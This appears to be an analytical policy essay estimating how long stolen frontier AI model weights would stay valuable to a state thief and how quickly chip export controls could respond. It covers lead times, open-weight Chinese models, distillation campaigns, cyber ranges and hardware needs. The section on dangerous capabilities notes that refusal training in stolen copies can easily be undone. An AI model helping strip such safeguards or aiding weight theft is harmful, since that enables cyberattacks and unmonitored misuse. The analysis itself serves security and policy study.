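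The seven-week estimate is probably a little too short. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one smaller than the measurement error, and it says several leads would be longer if it counted only clear differences. The index also leaves out models that developers keep to themselves. A thief who took a model before its release would gain the weeks or months the developer had planned to hold it back. Mythos, which Lohn thought a government might have to steal to assess, was closed to outside testers at the time.

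Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from an American developer, according to Epoch AI. So when a stolen model loses first place, it is overtaken by another American model, and it may still be far better than anything the thief can build. The seven weeks matter to a state that wants to be ahead of the United States, but a state that wants to improve on its current level would measure its gain from there.

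### The thief's own starting point

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on securing weights, said in an interview that whether the next generation of models would quickly make stolen ones worthless depends on what the attacker wants. In a contest between countries, Nevo said, a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

Most of this literature treats China as the likeliest thief, and China's distance from the frontier is fairly well measured. Many of the measurements concern open-weight models, which anyone can download, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models. Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 and identified the most recent earlier leader that was not significantly better. That leader was four months old on average, or six months old if the open model's estimated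 score had to be higher than the leader's.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, on hacking tasks. These included 70 separate problems and a set of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step without help. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same two models across several subjects, and DeepSeek published its own estimate, which Lawfare quotes.

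| Estimate | Model | Distance behind the US frontier |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, overall | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese model | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

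The estimates agree more closely than one might expect, given that CAISI has some reason to find Chinese models weak and DeepSeek has some reason to find its own strong. They may all be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. It also notes that the leading American companies don't always release their best work. V4-Pro did worse on AISI's cyber ranges than on AISI's separate cyber tasks. On the main range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking even when it was released.

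These distances describe the past. The useful period of a theft depends on how long the thief's own developers would need to reach the stolen model's level. Let $S$ be the stolen model's score on Epoch AI's index, $U_0$ the score of the thief's best model on the day of the theft, and $r$ the number of points a year by which the thief's own models improve. The stolen model is then better than the thief's own for

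$$T = \frac{S - U_0}{r}$$

years. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the index in June 2026 with 161.3. The best Chinese score in Epoch AI's data was 153.2, for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, so the difference was 8.1 points. Chinese models had improved at about 14 points a year since December 2025, or 10 a year if the count starts in July 2025. At those rates China would have needed roughly 7 to 10 months to match GPT-5.5 Pro without stealing it. The scores are uncertain enough that the ranges for the two models overlap slightly, so the true figure could be a good deal lower.

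Anything that slows the thief's own developers makes $T$ longer, and chip controls are meant to slow them. If tighter controls cut Chinese progress to 5 points a year, the same stolen model would stay ahead of China's own models for about 19 months. A government that answers a theft with chip controls therefore makes the stolen model scarcer and more valuable to its holder, while also limiting how many copies the holder can run.

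Nevo's "years" looks too long for China on these numbers. It also looks too long for a state with no strong AI developers. Such a state could be several years from building anything comparable, but it can download GLM-5.2 today, so it starts from the best open-weight model, four to eight months behind the frontier. Theft could still save either kind of state years if it sped up the thief's later progress, or if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

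### Speeding up research

A rival's researchers can work out some of the developer's methods from stolen weights. They can use the model to write code, design experiments and produce training data. They can also train smaller models to imitate it, without the developer watching for suspicious accounts.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), is mainly about algorithmic insights, which it defines as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It treats model weights as a side issue. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. RAND judges that stealing these insights could let an adversary make years of progress in less time.

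A developer that is $L$ months behind in its methods, and acquires all the missing ones at once, gains as much as if its training hardware had grown by a factor of

$$2^{L/8}$$

For a developer seven months behind, the gain is a factor of about 1.8. To cancel it, a chip control would have to remove about 45 per cent of the computing power the developer uses for training. That percentage is an upper limit for a theft of weights alone, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that weights reveal some of the innovations behind them. Much of the rest is in code, documents, conversations and staff's memories. The eight-month figure only covers the years up to 2023, and the gains may have come faster or slower since.

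A technique that a Chinese laboratory learns from a stolen model stays useful after a better model comes out, because the laboratory uses it in its later models. The advantage lasts until the laboratory's own researchers would have found the technique anyway.

The same holds for progress that researchers make with the stolen model's help. Suppose the model makes a laboratory's research go $m$ times as fast, and the laboratory would have had an equally good assistant of its own after $T$ months. By then it has gained

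$$(m-1)\,T$$

months of extra progress. If $m$ is 1.5 and $T$ is 7 to 10 months, the gain is between three and a half and five months, and the laboratory keeps it. But $m$ is the number nobody knows. It was probably close to 1 for the models of 2024, and developers' claims about later models rest mostly on their own measurements.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, uses much larger values. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the company's algorithmic research. Early in 2027 Chinese spies copy the weights. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its best developer goes from about six months behind before the theft to about two months behind by the autumn. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has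 concentrated much of its computing power at one heavily protected site.

The assumption about computing power is realistic, since estimates of China's actual share run from 9 to 14 per cent depending on whether they include rented chips. The scenario's outcome depends mostly on the assumption about Agent-2. A model that triples the speed of research is worth far more than one that only scores well on benchmarks, and a few months' lead in such a model means more progress than it did when people did all the research. Even so, the Chinese developer in the scenario doesn't overtake OpenBrain, because with fewer chips it can run fewer copies of the stolen model and fewer of the experiments that the copies propose.

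The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, similarly argues that the models most worth stealing are those that American companies use internally to automate research or generate training data. It adds that Chinese developers could bypass the chip controls by transferring a stolen model's abilities to smaller, cheaper models. "Bypass" is too strong, because although a smaller model needs less computing power to run, the transfer itself takes computing power, and so does research on later models. Of the possible uses of stolen weights, speeding up research is the one that a lasting chip shortage would hurt most.

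### Using one dangerous capability

A state that wants a model for cyberattacks needs one that can break into the networks it cares about. If a model can do that in May, it is no less useful when an American company releases a stronger one in July. Nevo worried most about this use, and took little comfort in the original developer being further ahead a few months later.

The stolen copy is also easier to misuse than the original. A company that serves its model over the internet can monitor requests, block accounts, update its filters and withdraw the model. As AISI explains in the case of open-weight models, the company can do none of this to copies that other people hold. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and people with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI concludes that publishing the weights of a dangerous model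 creates a persistent and irreversible risk. Theft gives fewer people the weights than publication does, but the thief's copy is just as permanent.

AISI's main cyber range gives some idea of what such a model can do and how little it costs. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, across about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. One attempt, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000. The simulation had no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real target would be harder.

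A model's cyber abilities become less useful over time as its targets improve their defences. AISI describes the months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time, in which organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. Many organisations are slow to install repairs, however. There may be no such remedy for other dangerous abilities, such as help with making a biological weapon.

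The second is that the thief's own models improve until it no longer needs the stolen one. On AISI's figures, that takes four to seven months. It could take longer to match the current models that are best at hacking, because AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it warns that its results do not predict when open-weight models will catch up. Once they do, the thief no longer needs the stolen model, but its targets are still in danger. The effects of what the thief did in the meantime may also last. The Russian group that hid a backdoor in software updates from SolarWinds reached 18,000 organisations and, by one estimate, had about 14 months of undetected access.

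### What it takes to run a copy

How much chip controls can hinder a thief's use of stolen weights depends on how many chips the thief needs. At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model that fits on two servers of eight H100s occupies 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 12.5 chips. If the supporting software takes a tenth of each chip's memory, the weights fill about 14 of the 16 chips, which leaves about two for the model's working memory.

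At 16 chips a copy, 100,000 H100s could run

$$\frac{100{,}000}{16} = 6{,}250$$

copies at once, each serving many requests. By ChinaTalk's inventory, 100,000 H100s would be less than 6 per cent of the computing power inside China. A team of hackers could manage with ten copies, or 160 chips. A research programme with a thousand copies working around the clock would need 16,000 chips, before counting the chips for its experiments. Only a state that wanted to offer the model to hundreds of millions of people, or to use it for surveillance on that scale, would need a large part of its national stock.

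Some of the example's assumptions favor the thief. American developers don't publish the size of their best models, and a model five times as large would need 80 chips per copy, so 100,000 chips would run only 1,250 copies. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the number of chips per copy. Long tasks, such as an hours-long attack, use more working memory and leave room for fewer requests. The 16 chips running each copy must also exchange data quickly, so chips scattered among many owners are of little use for this until someone gathers them into servers.

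In other ways it is too strict. Developers can often store each parameter in less than a byte, with some loss of quality. Chinese chips have more memory than the H100, and ten of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs have as much as sixteen H100s. Those chips lack good software, though, so the next question is how long a thief would need to get a stolen model working on them.

Any chip with enough memory can store the weights, but the programs that run a model are written for particular hardware. A thief who took the weights without the programs would have to write new programs. Nevo thinks a thief might also need the model's exact design, which can't always be inferred from the weights, but considers such obstacles small compared with producing the model.

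Adapting stolen weights to run on Nvidia chips, which Chinese developers know well, might take days or weeks. Adapting them to Huawei chips is harder, but it is possible and easier than training on those chips. DeepSeek, which had failed to train on Huawei chips, runs its finished V4 model on them, according to Lawfare. Nobody has published how long that adaptation took, and DeepSeek had the advantage over a thief of knowing its own model's design.

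Allowing up to three months to get a stolen model running on Huawei chips seems reasonable, but it is a guess. If the model would otherwise have stayed ahead of the thief's own models for 7 to 10 months, that delay would leave 4 to 10 months of use, depending on the chips. A thief with a few thousand spare Nvidia chips would lose almost no time.

### No confirmed theft, and the nearest thing to one

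As of early December 2026, no government or AI developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. The known breaches involved other information. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of how the company's systems were designed, and a former Google employee whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

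The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because thieves who copy a file leave the original in place, and a company that discovered the copying might have reasons to keep quiet. Security at the leading companies also seems to be below what RAND thinks they need against a capable state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report of 4 December that put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. The report relies on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not verify it. In RAND's version of the scale for algorithmic insights, level 3 gives meaningful protection against insiders and organised criminals, but companies might be unable to take some of the measures at levels 4 and 5 without government help.

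The closest real case to weight theft is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This is lawful and common when a developer owns both models. American companies forbid rivals to distill their models, and in 2026 the companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of doing so on a very large scale.

OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations early in the year, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among others, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic said that companies reselling access to its Claude models ran networks of fraudulent accounts, one with more than 20,000 at the same time, and hid the extraction among ordinary requests. It also said that when it closed accounts, others replaced them within hours. Just Security reports that MiniMax's campaign was the largest, with over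 13 million exchanges, mostly about getting a model to write software on its own. DeepSeek used Claude to grade its own model's answers during training.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the charge in a memo in April. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called it pure slander. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, and dated their campaigns back to late 2024. The advisory also listed which American models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reported that the advisory treats distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

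All of these claims come from accusers with commercial or diplomatic reasons to make them, but the advisory and Anthropic's account are detailed enough to be hard to dismiss. Some press reports are imprecise about what happened. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreigners breaking into American networks to extract models, but the practice Anthropic described requires only accounts and questions and does not involve taking the weights.

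Distillation therefore gives a rival less than theft would. Kratsios said that distilled copies look similar to the originals and cost far less, but lack their full capabilities. Distillation also requires continued access, because the rival has to start again with each new American model. American developers can make that harder, as they did in late 2026 with safeguards that reportedly held up Zhipu's GLM-5.5. A thief needs to take a model's weights only once, and the developer cannot then cut off access by closing an account.

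If distillation has been helping Chinese models stay within four to eight months of the frontier, stealing a model's weights would gain China less than it otherwise would. Safeguards that worked against distillation would slow Chinese progress and so make stolen weights more valuable to China.

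## Controls imposed after a theft: the two timelines compared

A chip control imposed in response to a theft has to take effect while the stolen model is still worth running. The model is likely to remain the best in the world for about a month, and better than the thief's own models for 7 to 10 months. It can stay useful for longer if it speeds up the thief's research. The table below shows how long the restrictions since 2018 took to work. Its last column gives a judgement of how well the dates would hold up if better data became available.

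| Restriction | Date | Stockpile or notice | First measurable effect | Recovery or substitute | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing of Fujian Jinhua | October 2018 | No notice; materials for about 5 months | Expansion ended within days, pilot line after about 5 months | Restart with Huawei's help after 49 months | Medium |
| Foreign-made chips for Huawei | May 2020 | 4 months for existing orders, after a year of warning | 5–7 months (revenue) | 39 months (7-nanometre phone chip) | Medium |
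| Nvidia's A100 and H100, then A800 and H800 | October 2022 and 2023 | Little needed | No fall in legal imports for 30 months | Weaker Nvidia chips, almost at once | Medium |
| Nvidia's H20 | April 2025 | Purchases ahead of an expected rule | 6–18 months (prices) | Weaker graphics cards, in short supply | Low |
| HBM | December 2024 | 4 weeks, after 9 months of signals; 13 million stacks | Perhaps within a year; stockpile gone after 18–24 months | Chinese HBM, mid-2027 at the earliest | Medium |
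| EUV lithography | 2019 | None | 4–7 years | None likely before 2030 | Medium |
| Other advanced tools | 2022–2024 | Months of notice and record purchases | No fall in spending by early 2026 | Chinese tools, about 35% of 2025 installations | Medium |
| Rented computing power | November 2026 | 90 days; nothing to store | New deliveries within weeks, existing contracts from February 2027 | 9–20 months, by calculation | Low |

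Advance notice lengthened most of these lags by giving buyers time to stockpile. The lags were shorter when the target relied on foreigners, as Jinhua relied on its suppliers' engineers and a company that rents chips relies on the chips' owner.

The effects of chip controls fade when a substitute arrives, even a worse one such as Huawei's 2023 phone chip. The substitute can also come from outside China, as when Nvidia replaced its own barred chips.

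The cases are less alike than they look in a single table. Huawei's 5 to 7 months come from phone production, which uses up chips, so that estimate would be too short for AI data centres. The effects also differ in kind. Higher prices in 2026 show that Chinese buyers wanted more chips than they could get, but they don't measure how much computing power those buyers lost.

Only Jinhua, Huawei's phone business and rented computing power show a clear effect within seven months, and only the last concerns AI chips in data centres. All these lags are counted from the day the restriction took effect, but a stolen model starts losing value on the day of the theft.

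### How long a government takes to respond

American officials have taken years to respond to technology thefts. The Jinhua listing came 39 months after the alleged theft began. More recently, Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was accused of taking more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, he downloaded files shortly before he resigned in December 2023, and a US court convicted him in January 2026. The State Department sanctioned his Shanghai start-up on 19 October 2026, 34 months after he left Google.

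The sanctions also covered MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture firm, which denies investing in the start-up. The sanctions may freeze assets and restrict banking, but they do not reduce anyone's computing power. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Export controls require much less proof than a conviction, but they have also been slow. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, about two years after it began investigating. Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that several departments had agreed on the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Bessent was deflecting blame at the time, though Senator Pete Ricketts gave a similar account.

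Detection may take longer still. In the CSIS paper, Harithas warns that the United States may discover major Chinese advances one or two years late, because Beijing has good reason to hide them until they are complete. He was writing about China's own breakthroughs, and a stolen model running on ordinary servers would probably be harder to notice than a new cluster or chip.

### A theft on 1 January 2027: the weights as the best available model

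Suppose China copies the weights of the leading American model on 1 January 2027, and wants them only because they are better than anything its own developers have. Suppose also that the response is far quicker than in any of these precedents. The American developer notices the copying on 1 March, intelligence agencies identify the thief by 1 May, and new BIS restrictions take effect on 1 June.

By then the thief would have been running the model on Nvidia chips for months, and on Huawei chips since April at the latest. At recent rates of progress, China's own models would match the stolen model between 1 August and 1 November. The new restrictions would therefore have two to five months to work.

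Little would be left to ban. With H200 shipments stopped, the main Nvidia product still on sale in China is the RTX PRO 5500 graphics card. If Nvidia fills 5 to 10 per cent of the orders for 6 million cards during 2027, Chinese customers will get 300,000 to 600,000. A card that needs no licence has to stay below 4,800 on BIS's measure of arithmetic speed, so each is worth at most

$$\frac{4{,}800}{15{,}832} \approx 0.30 \text{ H100e.}$$

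That makes at most 90,000 to 180,000 H100e over the year. The table compares a ban on those cards with the other restrictions BIS could impose on 1 June.

| Restriction from 1 June 2027 | First loss of computing power | Loss by 1 November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power, with no grace period | June 2027 | About 500,000 H100e, if half of it survived the February deadline |
| Remaining Nvidia cards | June 2027 | At most 40,000–75,000 H100e |
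| Supplies for Chinese memory plants | November 2027 | Almost none |
| Servicing of chipmaking tools | June–December 2028 | None |
| Sales of new tools | 2028 | Almost none |

By the earlier calculations, the stock inside China is 2.1 to 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2026, so the ban on cards would reduce it by 2 to 4 per cent. If BIS had imposed the ban on the day of the theft, the loss by 1 November would still be only 3 to 7 per cent. Beijing could more than make up for that loss by admitting the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the United States already treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes.

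Cutting off access to rented computing power is the only control that would take effect in time. It would have little effect, though, because a state would run the stolen weights at home, and a team of hackers using them would need few chips.

### The same theft when the weights speed up research

Now suppose the dates are the same, but the stolen model can speed up AI research by a factor of $m$, and the American developer uses it too. Without a theft, the developer's lead would grow by $m - 1$ months every month, because China's researchers would still be working at the old speed. A lead of 7 months on 1 January would become 12 months by 1 November if $m$ were 1.5, and 27 months if $m$ were 3, the value in *AI 2027*.

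The theft removes most of that growth. China would keep pace if it could run the model as widely as the American developer does, but it has far fewer chips. How much this matters depends on how strongly research depends on computing power. Let $\alpha$ measure that dependence. At $\alpha = 1$, halving the computing power halves the pace of research, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it slows research by about 30 per cent. To cancel the speed-up from the stolen model, a control would have to remove a share

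$$1 - m^{-1/\alpha}$$

of the computing power used for research. For $m = 1.5$ this is 33 per cent at $\alpha = 1$ and 56 per cent at $\alpha = 0.5$. For $m = 3$ it is 67 and 89 per cent.

By ChinaTalk's median estimates, rented chips made up about 36 per cent of the computing power available to Chinese developers. Withdrawing all of them at once would roughly cancel a speed-up of 1.5 if $\alpha$ is 1, but only 1.25 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the cut would fall on the whole country and the stolen model might be in one laboratory. In that case Beijing could gather other companies' chips there, as Harithas expects.

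Slower-acting restrictions are more useful here than in the first scenario, because faster research leaves a lasting gain. A ban on servicing imposed in June 2027 would begin to reduce Chinese chip output between June and December 2028. By then China would already have gained 3.5 to 5 months of research at $m = 1.5$, or 14 to 20 months at $m = 3$. The ban could not undo that gain, but it would leave China with fewer new chips on which to use it. The ban would come in time only if the contest were still undecided in 2029.

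### Punishment, deterrence and bargaining

On these dates, critics are mostly right that controls imposed after a theft work only as punishment, because most of the harm to the thief would come after the stolen model had lost its advantage. A government that wanted to stop the thief sooner would have to attack the chips already installed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states already deter one another's bids for AI dominance with the threat of sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A cyberattack could work within days, but a strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war, and the paper itself calls for states to agree on clear steps of escalation beforehand.

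Defenders of the existing controls can accept that new ones come too late, because their argument is about the computing power a thief has on the day of the theft, which depends far more on decisions made years earlier. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the January 2026 licensing rule would let China buy just under a million H200s. Those chips would have more than five times the computing power of all the cards a ban in 2027 could withhold over a full year. The argument is weak only for uses that need few chips, such as hacking.

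To prevent the theft in the first place, a threat of further controls would have to involve something China still gets and wants. By December 2026 that meant mainly foreign servicing, the older DUV machines, weaker graphics cards and any rentals BIS chose to license. Tang and Tran warn that each added condition can shorten the period in which China depends on American suppliers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, threats to withhold chips will lose much of their force.

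Deterrence also requires Beijing to believe that Washington will act after a theft and hold back otherwise. The record so far gives Beijing little reason to believe either. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved listing the firms, including CXMT, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The unused list could serve as a threat, but it could equally suggest that Washington will always find a reason to wait. The United States also tightened the rules on rented computing power in November without any confirmed theft of weights. If controls tighten whatever China does, it gains little by refraining from theft.

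Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly against relying on chip controls, because smuggling undermines enforcement, better algorithms replace hardware, and much of the benefit of AI now comes from spreading smaller models through the economy. It also argues that Washington's policy changes make planning difficult for Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Its main example, DeepSeek, is less convincing than it looks, because the company trained on legally bought Nvidia chips and still complains of a shortage.

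Beijing's refusal of most H200s is better evidence for Chatham House's conclusion, since a threat to withhold them again would have little effect. Chatham House recommends adding limits on training compute, checks on who uses AI through the cloud, and limits on what users can ask a model and how often. Restricting queries might hinder distillation, but it would do nothing against a thief running its own copy of the model.

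The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the value of export controls depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. Over the longer period, China may become self-sufficient in chips, and the controls will have sped that up while costing American companies revenue. New controls imposed after a theft look weak in either case. If transformative AI is two years away, restrictions on tools and servicing have too little time to work. If it is a decade away, the stolen model will be obsolete long before then.

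Controls imposed after a theft have their best chance of working if the stolen model speeds up research in 2027 but the decisive systems arrive around 2030. By then, restrictions on servicing and memory would have reduced China's supply of chips, provided its own toolmakers had not filled the gap.

### Making a control work sooner

Governments could shorten the lag most easily by giving no notice, as BIS already can. Its December 2024 rules took effect at once, although *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) notes that companies had until 31 December to comply with some of them. That delay probably gave Huawei about eleven more months of production. BIS made a smaller concession in November 2026, when it allowed 30 days for some shipments already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster.

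Sellers bear most of the cost of abrupt rules. Samsung would have lost more than $1 billion in sales, and other companies would have goods in transit that they could not deliver. BIS can still collect comments after a rule takes effect, but any mistakes in the rule will already be in force.

The Megaspeed listing shows how easily the wording of a control can be disputed. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports McGuire's complaint that the listing lacks the footnote that extends American rules to foreign-made goods, which he thought might be an oversight or a deliberate choice. According to the article, another rule already covers advanced Nvidia and AMD chips wherever they are made, and the listing adds a presumption that licences will be refused. The loophole is therefore probably narrow, but a similar gap in a rule issued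 overnight could matter more.

Withdrawing rented computing power is the fastest measure. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already meter their customers' use and can, in principle, cut it off in real time. The companies would lose revenue, and their other foreign customers might wonder whether they would be cut off too. Chinese developers would turn to smuggled chips or to providers outside American control. To catch a job split across ten clusters, regulators might have to set their threshold ten times lower, which would mean closer monitoring of innocent universities and start-ups.

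Ending foreign servicing would take a year or more to work, and longer if Chinese fabs have stored enough parts. The MATCH Act's negotiating period would give them more time to buy parts. A ban agreed in secret by Washington, The Hague and Tokyo would work better, but ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose their service business in China. The Dutch government already opposes the MATCH Act, so it seems unlikely to agree to a harsher ban. Withdrawing the engineers would also use up one of the allies' strongest remaining threats.

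Revoking export licences stops future deliveries but doesn't remove the chips already delivered. Nvidia has software that can report which country a chip is in, but according to Tang and Tran it seems to work only on Blackwell-class chips and can't switch them off. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026, so revocation can be expensive for the seller. It also gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

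Preparing measures in advance would shorten the slowest part of the response, the months of argument between departments. Before any theft, officials could draft the rules, agree on the evidence they need, and obtain allied consent. They could also attach conditions to US chip exports, such as approved locations, screened users and regular audits. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought this "quite doable" for data centres abroad. Someone would have to pay for the checks on each exported chip.

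Keeping the penalties secret would be the hard part, as the long run-up to the memory controls showed. If the United States published a list of penalties, Beijing would know exactly what to stockpile. An automatic trigger would get round the reluctance that held back the June 2026 listings, but it would take the decision away from the president in a crisis. If the intelligence agencies named the wrong country, the United States would punish a country that had stolen nothing.
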